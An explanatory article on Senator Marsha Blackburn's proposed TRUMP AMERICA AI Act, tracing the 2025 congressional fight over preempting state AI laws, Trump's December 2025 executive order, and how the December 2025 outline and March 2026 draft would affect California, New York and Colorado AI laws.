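# The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act: Senator Blackburn's proposal for a federal AI law

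## Federal preemption and the 2025 fight over state AI laws

The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act is a proposal by US Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, for a single federal AI law that would replace some state AI laws. Blackburn published a summary on 19 December 2025. On 18 March 2026 she published a 291-page discussion draft, which is bill text circulated for comment before it is formally introduced. The proposal grew out of a fight in Congress during 2025 over whether states should be free to regulate AI at all. Blackburn changed her position twice in three days during that fight.

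### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to apply it even when it conflicts with their own state's laws. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, describes the forms of preemption that the Supreme Court recognises.

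Express preemption is the simplest kind. Congress writes a clause into a statute forbidding states to regulate some matter, and courts decide how broadly the clause applies. Courts can also infer preemption without such a clause. They find field preemption where Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly, or the federal interest is so dominant, that no room remains for the states, as with nuclear safety and locomotive equipment. They find conflict preemption where a company cannot obey both the federal and the state rule, or where it could obey both but the state rule obstructs what Congress set out to achieve.

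A single statute can preempt in more than one of these ways. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that federal car safety rules barred an injured driver's state-law claim, even though the statute's preemption clause did not cover it. Drafters who want to protect particular state laws therefore add a savings clause, which lists what the statute does not preempt, and courts must interpret that clause too.

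Since 1947, the Supreme Court has often presumed that Congress does not intend to displace the states' traditional power over health, safety and welfare unless that purpose is "clear and manifest". It has applied the presumption unevenly, as Adkins and colleagues show, and in 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute contains an express preemption clause. Several federal appeals courts have followed that suggestion, but one still applies the presumption, at least for subjects that states have historically regulated. This disagreement would affect how courts interpret an AI law with a loosely worded preemption clause.

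How much power a preemptive federal law takes from the states depends on whether it sets a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a minimum standard that states may exceed, while a ceiling is also a maximum, so states may not be stricter. For example, Congress might require the developers of the largest AI models to report a serious safety incident within 15 days, while New York requires a report within 72 hours. If the federal rule is a floor, New York's deadline stays in force, and a developer can satisfy both laws by reporting within 72 hours. A federal ceiling would override New York's deadline, even though developers could comply with both laws.

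Supporters of a ceiling usually argue that a company selling nationwide should face one set of rules, written by people with national expertise. Opponents answer that states can try different policies and are closer to their voters, and that lawsuits under state law compensate people whom federal regulators failed to protect. The division does not follow party lines. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who works on children's online safety, wanted "a floor rather than a ceiling" on that subject because states respond to parents faster than Washington does (Mitchell, 2026, *This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump's Federal AI Guidebook*).

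### The state laws in dispute

Three state laws come up most often. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to publish how they manage catastrophic risks such as mass casualties or very large property damage, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes much the same duties with a shorter reporting deadline and higher maximum fines. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 placed a duty of care on those who build "high-risk" AI systems (developers) and those who use them (deployers), requiring both to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable discrimination in decisions such as those about jobs and loans.

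The first two laws are similar. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to the New York Law Journal (2025), New York's act went no further in substance because Governor Kathy Hochul had made her signature conditional on amendments. Hochul first signed it on 19 December 2025, the day Blackburn published her summary, and signed the final version in March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California in Regulating Development of Frontier AI Models*. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, so they apply to only a handful of companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for a repeat violation in New York.

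Colorado's 2024 act covered far more businesses, because a bank or an employer using ordinary software could be a deployer. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026 but never did, because Governor Jared Polis signed a lighter replacement on 14 May, according to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). The new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains.

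### The moratorium in Congress

Only Colorado's law had been enacted when the House of Representatives took up preemption in May 2025. Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, their party's tax and spending package, which the House passed on 22 May by a single vote. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that made AI easier to adopt and generally applicable laws that were not specific to AI, such as those on fraud or consumer protection.

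Preemptive statutes normally replace state rules with a federal one, but the moratorium included no federal rule. Supporters thought Congress could use the ten years to write one, while opponents objected that nobody would have to. Blackburn later called the idea "AI amnesty".

The House text posed a procedural problem in the Senate because the package was moving under budget reconciliation. That process lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but excludes provisions with no real bearing on federal spending or revenue, and a ban on state laws alone neither spends nor raises money. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of broadband funding. States that wanted a share of new funds under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a federal scheme of about $42 billion to extend high-speed internet, would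 have to hold off enforcing their AI laws.

It was unclear how much money a defiant state would lose. If the condition covered only the new funds, a state could decline them at little cost. If it also let the federal government take back BEAD grants it had already promised (known as deobligation), few states could have afforded to refuse. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI published two commentaries on the question within a week in June. He wrote the second, *The AI moratorium* (Bullock, 2025), because the text had changed, apparently to satisfy the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what reconciliation allows.

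Blackburn was among the Republicans who objected. Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and Blackburn was a lead sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, which Congress had still not passed. She argued that Congress should not stop states from protecting people until it had passed its own protections. This position left her free to support preemption that came with federal standards.

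On 29 June Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise. The moratorium would last five years instead of ten, and states could keep laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, likeness or voice, provided those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics objected to this condition because almost any law affecting AI places some burden on it, and a company could have argued in court that a child safety law placed too much. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day, saying the language did not protect the people who most needed it, and joined Democrats in an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 in the early hours of 1 July 2025, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina casting the only vote against.

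The 99 to 1 vote, which opponents of preemption have cited ever since, overstates the opposition. Cruz voted to strike his own provision and kept arguing for preemption. Once the compromise had collapsed, senators who favoured a moratorium had little to gain by voting for a provision that was going to fail. The vote does show that this moratorium, with no federal standard behind it, could not hold a Senate majority, but it is weaker evidence about a bill that includes a standard.

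Blackburn's office later used her part in the episode to promote her own bill. Its press release, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), includes an endorsement from Steve Bannon, the broadcaster and former Trump adviser, which credits her with having "led the movement to defeat the AI amnesty push" but does not mention her deal with Cruz.

Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn. In November President Donald Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" in place of fifty state regimes, as quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group. House Republican leaders looked for a way to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress passes every year and that is therefore attractive to sponsors of measures that might fail alone. A draft executive order on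 state AI laws leaked on 20 November, and the White House then seemed to hold it back while Congress considered preemption, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Members of both parties and some governors objected to preemption, and the negotiators left it out of the defence bill. Trump signed the executive order on 11 December 2025, with Cruz at his side.

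### The December order, section by section

In Section 1 of the December order, Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump argued that fifty sets of rules make compliance hard, especially for start-ups, that some states require companies to "embed ideological bias within models", and that some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. The only law he named was Colorado's, which he said might force AI models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. He wanted Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would forbid conflicting state laws while protecting children, preventing censorship, respecting copyright and safeguarding communities.

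Section 2, a single sentence, makes it US policy to sustain and enhance the country's dominance in AI through "a minimally burdensome national policy framework". Later sections use this policy as the test for state laws. The order calls laws that fail the test "onerous" but does not define the word.

Section 3 of Trump's order gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment. Pam Bondi, then Attorney General, established the task force on 9 January 2026, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*.

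Both of the named grounds are hard to win on. Courts strike down state laws that discriminate against commerce from other states, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court upheld a California pork rule that mostly affected farmers elsewhere. Since that decision, challengers must show more than large effects outside the state. The preemption ground requires a federal regulation that conflicts with the state law, and no general federal regulation of AI existed in December 2025. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) predicts that the administration's theories will meet significant obstacles in court.

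The Justice Department first acted in April 2026, when it joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's act. The department argued that the act would force models to produce false results, and it objected to an exemption for algorithms designed to advance "diversity" or "redress historic discrimination". All sides soon asked the court to suspend its deadlines because the state legislature might change the law, and a magistrate judge shielded companies from penalties in the meantime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. The legislature then changed the law, which left the suit without the law it had challenged. In August the department backed xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on software that makes fake nude images of real people. It filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's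 views in someone else's case, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

**The review of state laws.** Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish an evaluation identifying onerous state AI laws and those that the task force should challenge. The list had to include, at a minimum, laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that compel developers or deployers to disclose information in ways that would violate the Constitution, in particular the First Amendment's protection of speech. Trump plainly had Colorado in mind for the first category. The second could cover the laws in California and New York, which work mainly by making developers publish and report information, if a court agreed that such duties amount to compelled speech. The Secretary could also name state laws that promote innovation.

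The Commerce Department missed the deadline of 11 March 2026. More than a month later, it had published neither the evaluation nor its rules on broadband money, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The delay mattered because other parts of the order depend on the list.

**The funding conditions.** Section 5 used federal funding to pressure states, as Cruz had in June. Within the same 90 days, the Commerce Department was to announce that states with onerous AI laws could not receive "non-deployment" money from BEAD, the part left over after a state has paid for its networks. The trade publication Broadband Breakfast put that money at about $21 billion in *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). Other federal agencies were to review their discretionary grants and decide whether they could require a state either to have no conflicting AI law or to sign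 a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted.

Funding conditions are weaker in an executive order than in a statute. Congress can attach conditions to money because it controls federal spending. An agency can add a condition only if the statute behind the grant allows it, so Trump limited the BEAD provision to "the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Mondaq's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations* explains that even when the statute allows a condition, it must be unambiguous, relate to the programme's purpose and not be so heavy that it coerces the state. To address the second requirement, the order told the Commerce Department to explain in its notice how differing state AI laws threaten broadband networks and the applications that run on them. A state could reply that Congress had considered tying BEAD money to AI laws only months before and had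 voted against it.

Section 6 of the order directed the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone, broadcast and internet networks, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This is the closest the order comes to a national rule, but it is also the order's most tentative provision, because the commission only had to consider adopting a standard. Its 90 days to open the proceeding began when the Commerce Department published its list, so the delay in publishing the list also delayed the proceeding. The commission may also lack the authority to adopt such a standard, because Congress gave it power over communications by wire and radio, and an AI model is not obviously either.

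The Federal Trade Commission enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In Section 7, Trump told its chairman to issue a policy statement explaining when that ban preempts state laws requiring changes to the truthful outputs of AI models. The argument is that a company selling an AI system implies that its answers are as accurate as the company can make them, so a state that makes the company alter accurate answers for a social goal is making it deceive its customers. On this reasoning, the company cannot obey both the state law and the federal ban, and the state law gives way under the ordinary rule of conflict preemption.

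The FTC missed its March deadline too, but later published a proposed statement along these lines, with comments open until 31 July 2026. In it, the agency said that Colorado's act "appears to coerce" companies into altering outputs, and that federal regulation impliedly preempts such a state law "to the extent it conflicts". This wording leaves open whether the act does coerce companies and how far it conflicts with federal law. Colorado had required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination, not to give false answers, and a company might have met that duty by testing its system or by telling people when it was in use. It could also have told customers about any adjustment to outputs, which would weaken the claim of deception. A policy statement only announces how an agency reads a statute, and a court could read it differently.

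**The request for legislation.** Section 8 is the part that bears most directly on Blackburn's bill. Trump told his Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, then the investor David Sacks, and his science adviser to prepare a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws. The recommendation was not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on:

- child safety;
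- AI computing and data centre infrastructure, except for generally applicable permitting reforms;
- the state government's own purchase and use of AI;
- "other topics as shall be determined".

These carve-outs limit only what the two advisers could recommend to Congress, not the task force in Section 3 or the funding conditions in Section 5. The White House said it would not go after state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). But that assurance is not in the order, and the Minnesota filing two months later is hard to reconcile with it. Section 8 set no deadline for the recommendation, which the administration published as a four-page framework on 20 March 2026, two days after Blackburn's draft.

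Section 9 contains the standard closing terms of an executive order. Officials must carry out the order consistently with existing law, and it gives nobody a right to sue.

### What it could mean to codify the order

The executive order did not itself change any state's law when Trump signed it. Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, treaties and "the Laws of the United States" override state law. Those laws are statutes passed by Congress and regulations that agencies make with powers Congress has given them, and a president's order to officials is neither. Trump could direct the Attorney General to sue and the FTC chairman to write a statement, but a judge could invalidate a state law only on grounds that existed before the order. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) said the agencies were unlikely to find a legal basis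 for broad preemption and advised businesses to keep complying with state law. Reed Smith's *Practical Impact of President Trump's New Executive Order Curbing State AI Laws* gave the same advice, saying that state AI laws stay in force until a court blocks them or Congress preempts them.

Trump acknowledged this in the order itself. In Section 1 he described the agencies' work as a stopgap "until such a national standard exists", and in Section 8 he asked for legislation to create one. Blackburn took up that request eight days later, when her office announced that the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act "would codify President Trump's executive order to create one rulebook" for AI.

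Codifying an executive order usually means writing its contents into a statute so that the next president cannot revoke them by signing another order. This order is hard to codify because it consists mostly of instructions to officials. Congress could make the task force permanent or give the broadband condition a firm legal basis, but the resulting statute would still not set rules for companies that build or use AI, because the order gives them no duties.

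Blackburn's claim makes more sense as a promise to deliver the federal framework called for in Section 8, which would override conflicting state laws but leave those on the listed subjects in place. Such a bill would need an express preemption clause broad enough to cover the state laws Trump complained about, and federal rules light enough to count as "minimally burdensome".

On a looser reading, a bill codifies the order if it serves the aims in Section 1. Blackburn's promise to protect "children, creators, conservatives, and communities" closely follows Trump's list of children, copyright, censorship and communities. But Trump named those aims without saying how to achieve them. A senator could write strict new duties for AI companies for each one and still claim to be carrying out the order, even if the companies found those duties more burdensome than the state laws they replaced.

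## The December 2025 summary of the bill

On 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump signed the December order, Blackburn published a press release and a five-page outline titled *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. The outline describes 26 sections, some of them in a single sentence. Blackburn released no legislative text with it, as Roll Call noted in *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). She promised to introduce the bill "in the new year".

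The summary outlines the bill without giving its text, so many details are missing. For example, Section 2 lists ten terms that the bill would define, including "Frontier AI Model" and "High-Risk AI System", but does not give the definitions. A company could learn from the summary which subjects Blackburn wanted to regulate, but often not whether the rules would apply to it or what it would pay for breaking them.

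### The name and the "4 Cs"

"TRUMP AMERICA AI" stands for "The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine Intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across ..." The acronym omits "Intelligence" and "by." "Interstate Chaos" refers to the variety of state laws that Trump had complained about.

In the press release, Blackburn sorted her main provisions under the "4 Cs" of children, creators, conservatives and communities. Each heading appealed to a group with its own grievance against technology companies. For parents, she included the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). For creators, she offered control over AI training and over digital replicas, which are computer-generated likenesses of a person's voice or appearance. This mattered in Nashville, where the music industry is a large constituency and Blackburn was seeking votes for governor. Conservatives who believe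 that AI systems are biased against them would get audits for political bias. For communities, she proposed quarterly reports on jobs lost to AI and a rule that data centres pay for their own energy and water infrastructure.

The package followed from Blackburn's position in June that federal protections must come before preemption. It also made tactical sense, because senators who wanted either preemption or KOSA might accept the other to get it. The Senate had rejected preemption on its own in July, and Congress had not passed KOSA on its own either.

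In the press release, Blackburn promises "one federal rulebook", but her list of provisions does not include any preemption of state law. She omitted the section on frontier developers, and her description of the section on digital replicas did not mention that it would "largely preempt" state laws on the subject. The headings were also broad enough to cover almost any provision. In December she did not list government testing of advanced AI or product liability for AI developers under any of them. By March, in *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she had put testing under communities and liability under children.

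### Section 4: frontier developers and preemption

Section 4 dealt with the subject on which California and New York had already legislated. It would have required large frontier developers to:

- write and carry out protocols for managing catastrophic risk;
- publish transparency reports about their frontier models;
- report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

DHS would also have had to set up a channel for developers and their employees to report critical safety incidents anonymously. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would have reviewed the section every year and recommended updates, presumably because any fixed definition of a frontier model soon goes out of date.

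These duties closely resemble those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, with a federal department in place of state offices. In return, Section 4 would have preempted state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, including those two. The outline makes no exception for stricter state laws, so the clause appears to preempt them too.

Blackburn's outline omits details that would determine whether the bill protected the public better than the state laws it displaced. It sets no deadline for reporting an incident and no penalty for failing to publish a protocol, and it does not say who would enforce Section 4. California and New York can both fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. A federal law with the same duties but no fines would have been weaker than those state laws. Large fines could have made it stronger, and it would have applied across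 the country.

The clause would not have displaced Colorado's AI Act, the main target of Trump's December order. Baker Donelson's *Emerging Federal AI Policy* explains that the act concerned algorithmic discrimination, whereas the clause covered catastrophic risk. The only other section that would have expressly displaced state law dealt with digital replicas. Colorado could therefore have kept enforcing its act unless a court found that it conflicted with another part of the bill.

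Section 24 would have protected generally applicable law, including common law (law that judges make case by case, such as negligence) and the rules for particular industries, but not statutes written for AI, like Colorado's. However, a state statute needs a savings clause like this one only if another part of the federal law could override it, and on most subjects nothing in the outline could have.

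### Provisions that Blackburn dropped by March

The March draft, which Senator Blackburn's office (2026) published under the same long title, begins with a table of contents covering 17 titles. Nine of the December sections are missing from it, although two have a weaker counterpart.

| December section | Subject | Closest provision in the March draft |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Catastrophic-risk duties and preemption for frontier developers | None |
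| 12 | Federal AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Section 911) |
| 14 | Annual reports on artificial general intelligence | None |
| 15 | Federal land and cleaned-up toxic sites for housing, data centres and power | None |
| 16 | Housing fund for veterans and middle-class workers | None |
| 18 | Right to sue over data used in AI training without consent | Narrower right for labelled content (Sections 1405 and 1406) |
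| 21 | Collective licensing of copyrighted works | None |
| 22 | Priority for US buyers of AI chips | None |
| 23 | Duties on very large platforms | None |

Title VI of the March draft also concerns the most advanced AI systems. It sets up a federal testing programme that was already in the outline as Section 9. It does not replace Section 4, and it does not require developers to publish anything.

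**Safety institute.** Section 12 would have created a Federal AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. The institute would have evaluated AI risks, including those to cybersecurity and biosecurity, standardised safety tests for frontier models, made voluntary agreements with developers and sent Congress annual recommendations on oversight. The Trump administration had already dropped "safety" from the name of NIST's existing AI Safety Institute in June 2025, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Blackburn adopted that name in the March draft.

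The substance changed less. The March center would still study how to test AI systems and how to keep people from using them to develop biological or chemical weapons. It would rely on public information and information that companies volunteered, and the draft gives NIST's director no new enforcement powers. The December institute would also have depended on voluntary agreements. The clearest loss is the annual advice to Congress on oversight. The center would instead report each year on what a consortium of companies, researchers and civil society groups had contributed to its work.

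Section 14 would have required companies pursuing artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, to send the institute annual progress reports. Blackburn did not specify what the reports should contain or whether the public could read them. The requirement applied only to "covered entities", meaning those above thresholds that the FTC would set, so a small laboratory with a promising method might have been exempt.

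**Training data and licensing.** Section 18 was probably the most expensive provision for AI developers. It would have let individuals sue any company that trained AI on their data without explicit consent. This data included copyrighted works, biometrics, location records and browsing history. Successful plaintiffs could have collected punitive damages, lawyers' fees and statutory damages, which are fixed by law and do not require proof of a loss. Companies could not have used their terms of service to force these claims into arbitration or to rule out class actions. Since developers train large models on text from across the internet, a class action over a single model could have included many millions of people.

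The March version protects a much smaller group. It covers only creative or journalistic content that carries a label recording where it came from, or that a developer should know has been unlawfully stripped of that label. The owner could sue over training without consent and recover compensation and legal costs, but not the statutory and punitive damages in the outline. People whose browsing history ended up in a training set would have no claim under this provision.

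Section 21 would have made it easier for AI developers to get permission to use copyrighted works. US courts normally treat price agreements between competitors as illegal regardless of their effects, so authors or record labels that negotiate jointly with an AI company risk breaking antitrust law. The section would have given them a limited exemption if they worked through registered licensing organisations, which would have had to offer all AI developers access on nondiscriminatory terms. Arbitrators would have settled disputes over rates, and any owner could have withdrawn and licensed alone. Without such a system, a developer that wants permission must approach each owner or publisher separately, which favours companies that can afford to do so.

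**Chips, platforms and land.** Section 22 would have required companies to offer advanced AI chips to American businesses before exporting them to China and other "countries of concern". Section 23 had little to do with AI. It applied to platforms whose US users equal at least 34% of the population, or roughly 115 million people. They would have had to work with rival services, and could not have favoured their own products or used sellers' data to compete with those sellers. Courts would have had to decide antitrust cases against these platforms within a year. Sections 15 and 16, on land and housing, were even further from Trump's request for a national AI standard.

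Blackburn also cut parts of sections that she otherwise kept. Section 3 would have required regular risk assessments of how AI platforms cause psychological, physical and financial harm. The March draft keeps the duty of care but drops the assessments. It also drops Section 20's requirement that developers publish records of the data their models used in training and in operation, with monthly updates for models that continuously draw on new content.

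Section 6 would have added a "Bad Samaritan" exception to Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. The exception would have allowed civil suits against platforms that purposefully facilitated or solicited content that violates federal criminal law. By March, Blackburn had replaced the exception with a full repeal of Section 230.

Her March press release gives no reason for any of these changes. An unnamed source in Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) said Blackburn had been working with the White House on the draft, and several of the cuts brought the bill closer to the "minimally burdensome" standard that Trump wanted. But pressure to lighten the bill cannot explain all of the changes, because repealing Section 230 went further than reforming it, and dropping Section 4 removed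 the clause that would have displaced the California and New York laws.

### The first supporters

The December press release lists only two supporters, Mike Davis and Steve Bannon, both allies of Trump. It lists no parents' groups, artists' organisations or technology companies.

Davis, who founded the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, said the bill would put the December order "into action". He praised it for pushing back on "blue-state speech policing and bias mandates" and for making sure that artists and writers "get paid". The outline gives weak support for his claim about speech policing and bias mandates. It would not have displaced Colorado's law, the leading example of a bias mandate, and Section 11 would have added a federal mandate, requiring regular evaluations of high-risk AI systems to prevent discrimination based on "protected characteristics, including political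 affiliation". Sections 18 and 21 gave stronger support for his point about payment, but neither survived intact.

Bannon wanted the bill for a different reason. He said it would set "an enforceable federal standard" so that "tech bros" could not get rich by exploiting Americans. His endorsement does not mention displacing state laws. The outline offered Davis relief from Democratic states and Bannon a way to restrain technology companies, so both could support it. These aims conflict wherever a Democratic state has passed a stricter rule than the federal one.

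### The Jones Walker analysis of January 2026

In *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, a commentary published on 23 January 2026, Loring and Ryan (2026), two lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, wrote that the proposal's most striking feature was "the gap between its stated deregulatory purpose and its actual regulatory density". They pointed to the duty of care, the overlapping kinds of liability, the bias audits and the federal testing that developers would have to join before releasing an advanced system. They advised companies not to expect preemption to lower their costs.

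The outline supports Loring and Ryan's point about density. Sixteen of its 26 sections would have placed a duty or a new liability on private companies, while only two would expressly have displaced state law. The burden would have been uneven, because Sections 4 and 9 applied only to developers of the most advanced systems and Section 23 to a handful of platforms, whereas the duty of care and product liability had no stated size limit. Loring and Ryan were right to worry about small developers, who could have faced suits from federal officials, state officials and private plaintiffs but had little money to defend themselves.

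The lawyers were less accurate about what preemption would replace. They said companies that had prepared for the laws of California, Colorado and New York would exchange one set of rules for another. That fits California and New York, whose frontier AI laws Section 4 would have displaced. But a business covered by Colorado's act would have had to comply with both that act and the new federal rules, so the lawyers understated the problem for such businesses.

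Some of their other conclusions went further than the outline could support. They predicted that the "Bad Samaritan" exception would force platforms to prove through discovery and trial that they had not facilitated or solicited illegal content. But the outline does not put the burden of proof on platforms, and the word "purposefully" might have let a court dismiss weak claims early. The point could not be settled without the statutory text, which Blackburn had not published.

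The commentary is also why later accounts often date the proposal to January 2026. It opens with "As of January 2026" and refers throughout to "the bill". The National Law Review (2026) republished it the same day under the same title, and Mondaq, a website that reprints law-firm commentary, also carried it. All three versions describe the outline of 19 December, and Blackburn did not release bill text until 18 March.

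## The March 2026 draft and what it would do to state laws

When Senator Blackburn released the text of her bill on 18 March 2026, her office again promised "one federal rulebook" for AI. The draft would nonetheless leave most existing state AI laws in force. It would bar states from going further than the federal rules only on digital replicas, and even there it exempts claims that exist on the day before the bill becomes law. On children's online safety and chatbots, it sets minimum standards that states could exceed. It also drops the December clause on frontier developers.

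### The 17 titles

Blackburn assembled much of the draft from bills that she and other senators had already introduced. Eight titles carry the name of an earlier bill, and Titles II, VI and X closely follow earlier bills without naming them. Each of these 11 bills had both a Republican and a Democratic sponsor.

| Title | Subject | Earlier bill and lead sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| I | Duty of care for chatbot developers | – |
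| II | Company reports on jobs affected by AI | AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (Hawley, Warner) |
| III | Repeal of Section 230 | Sunset Section 230 Act (Graham, Durbin) |
| IV | Children's online safety | Kids Online Safety Act (Blackburn, Blumenthal) |
| V | Chatbots and minors | GUARD Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) |
| VI | Federal testing of advanced AI | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) |
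| VII | Liability for AI products | AI LEAD Act (Durbin, Hawley) |
| VIII | Audits for political bias | – |
| IX | Voluntary standards and research prizes | Future of AI Innovation Act (Cantwell, Young) |
| X | Shared computing for researchers | CREATE AI Act (Heinrich, Young) |
| XI | Data centre energy costs | – |
| XII | Digital replicas | NO FAKES Act (Coons, Blackburn) |
| XIII | Subpoenas for AI training records | TRAIN Act (Welch, Blackburn) |
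| XIV | Labels showing where content came from | COPIED Act (Cantwell, Blackburn) |
| XV | Copyright and AI training | – |
| XVI | Federal purchases of AI | None; based on a Trump executive order of July 2025 |
| XVII | General provisions, including Section 1701 | – |

Roll Call reported that in the current Congress, most of the bills in the package had not gone through a markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. The bills had their own rules on state law, written by different senators for different subjects. Blackburn kept those rules instead of writing one preemption rule for the whole package.

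### What each title does to state law

**Children's online safety.** Title IV contains KOSA. Under Section 441 of the text that Senator Blackburn's office published, the title would preempt state law "only to the extent that such State law, rule, or regulation conflicts" with it. States could still enact laws that give "greater protection to minors". For example, Title IV would give a large platform 10 days to answer a report of harm to a minor, and a state could shorten that to five. A state could also extend the title's safeguards, which cover users under 17, to 17-year-olds.

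Section 441 would override a state law that stopped parents from changing their 12-year-old's privacy settings, because Title IV requires platforms to give parents that control. The state might argue that its law offers "greater protection" because some children are safer if their parents cannot see or change everything. The draft does not define that term, so a court would have to decide.

Section 422 of Title IV would leave state student privacy laws in place. Section 419 would let state attorneys general enforce the title's rules on safeguards, disclosure and transparency, but only the FTC could enforce its duty of care. Attorneys general also could not base a state-law claim on a breach of the federal duty, for example by arguing that the breach was an unfair business practice under a state consumer protection statute. States could still write their own duty of care.

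**Chatbots.** Under section 505(e), Title V would not affect the enforcement of any state law "at least as protective of users of artificial intelligence chatbots" as the title itself. The clause does not itself preempt weaker state laws, so a company challenging one would have to show that it conflicted with Title V under the ordinary rules of preemption. It is also unclear whether a court should compare the two laws as a whole or provision by provision, which matters when a state law is stricter on some points and looser on others.

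**AI liability.** Under Section 734, Title VII "supersedes State law only where State law conflicts with" its provisions. The word "only" makes it hard to argue that Congress meant to displace all state law on AI liability. But unlike Section 441, Section 734 does not expressly protect stricter state laws. A developer could therefore argue that a stricter state rule upsets a balance Congress had struck, much as Honda did in *Geier*. Section 721 weakens that argument because it forbids developers to use contracts to unreasonably limit their liability under the title "or applicable State law", which makes sense only if state liability claims continue alongside the federal one.

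**Digital replicas.** The only ceiling is in Section 1202(g), part of the NO FAKES Act in Title XII. It "shall preempt any cause of action under State law" that protects a person's voice or likeness from a digital replica "in an expressive work". The draft does not define an expressive work, but the term would normally include songs and films. The clause applies even where a company could easily obey both the state and the federal rule. It has three exceptions:

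- claims about digital replicas that already exist under state statutes or common law on the day before enactment;
- claims under state statutes on sexually explicit or election-related replicas, whenever the state passes them;
- existing claims against those who distribute products or services capable of making replicas.

The ceiling would therefore mostly stop states from creating new claims. A state could still pass its own law before the President signed the bill. The clause also applies only to causes of action (rights to sue), so states could presumably continue to criminalize some replicas.

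**Labels on AI content.** Title XIV has no general preemption clause. Section 1406 preserves state officials' power to bring cases in state court under "any civil or criminal law of the State", and Section 1407 preserves copyright owners' rights under other laws. Neither provision makes the federal rules a minimum that states may exceed or a maximum that they may not. Section 1406's provision applies only to the subsection on state enforcement, so a company could still argue that a state labelling law conflicts with the rest of the title.

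California's AI Transparency Act could cause such a dispute. It requires large providers of generative AI to embed hidden markers in the images, video and audio their systems produce. Title XIV would require companies to offer users a label but let users decide whether to include it. A company could argue that California had taken away a choice Congress meant to leave open. That argument succeeded in *Geier*, where federal regulators had let car makers choose among several kinds of safety restraint.

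Titles I, II, VI and VIII contain no preemption clause. They cover chatbot developers' duty of care, job reports, federal testing and political bias audits. State laws on these subjects would survive unless they conflicted with a specific federal requirement.

Title III would increase state power by repealing Section 230 two years after enactment. Section 230 preempts claims under state laws that are inconsistent with its liability shield, and online companies have often used this defence to defeat lawsuits.

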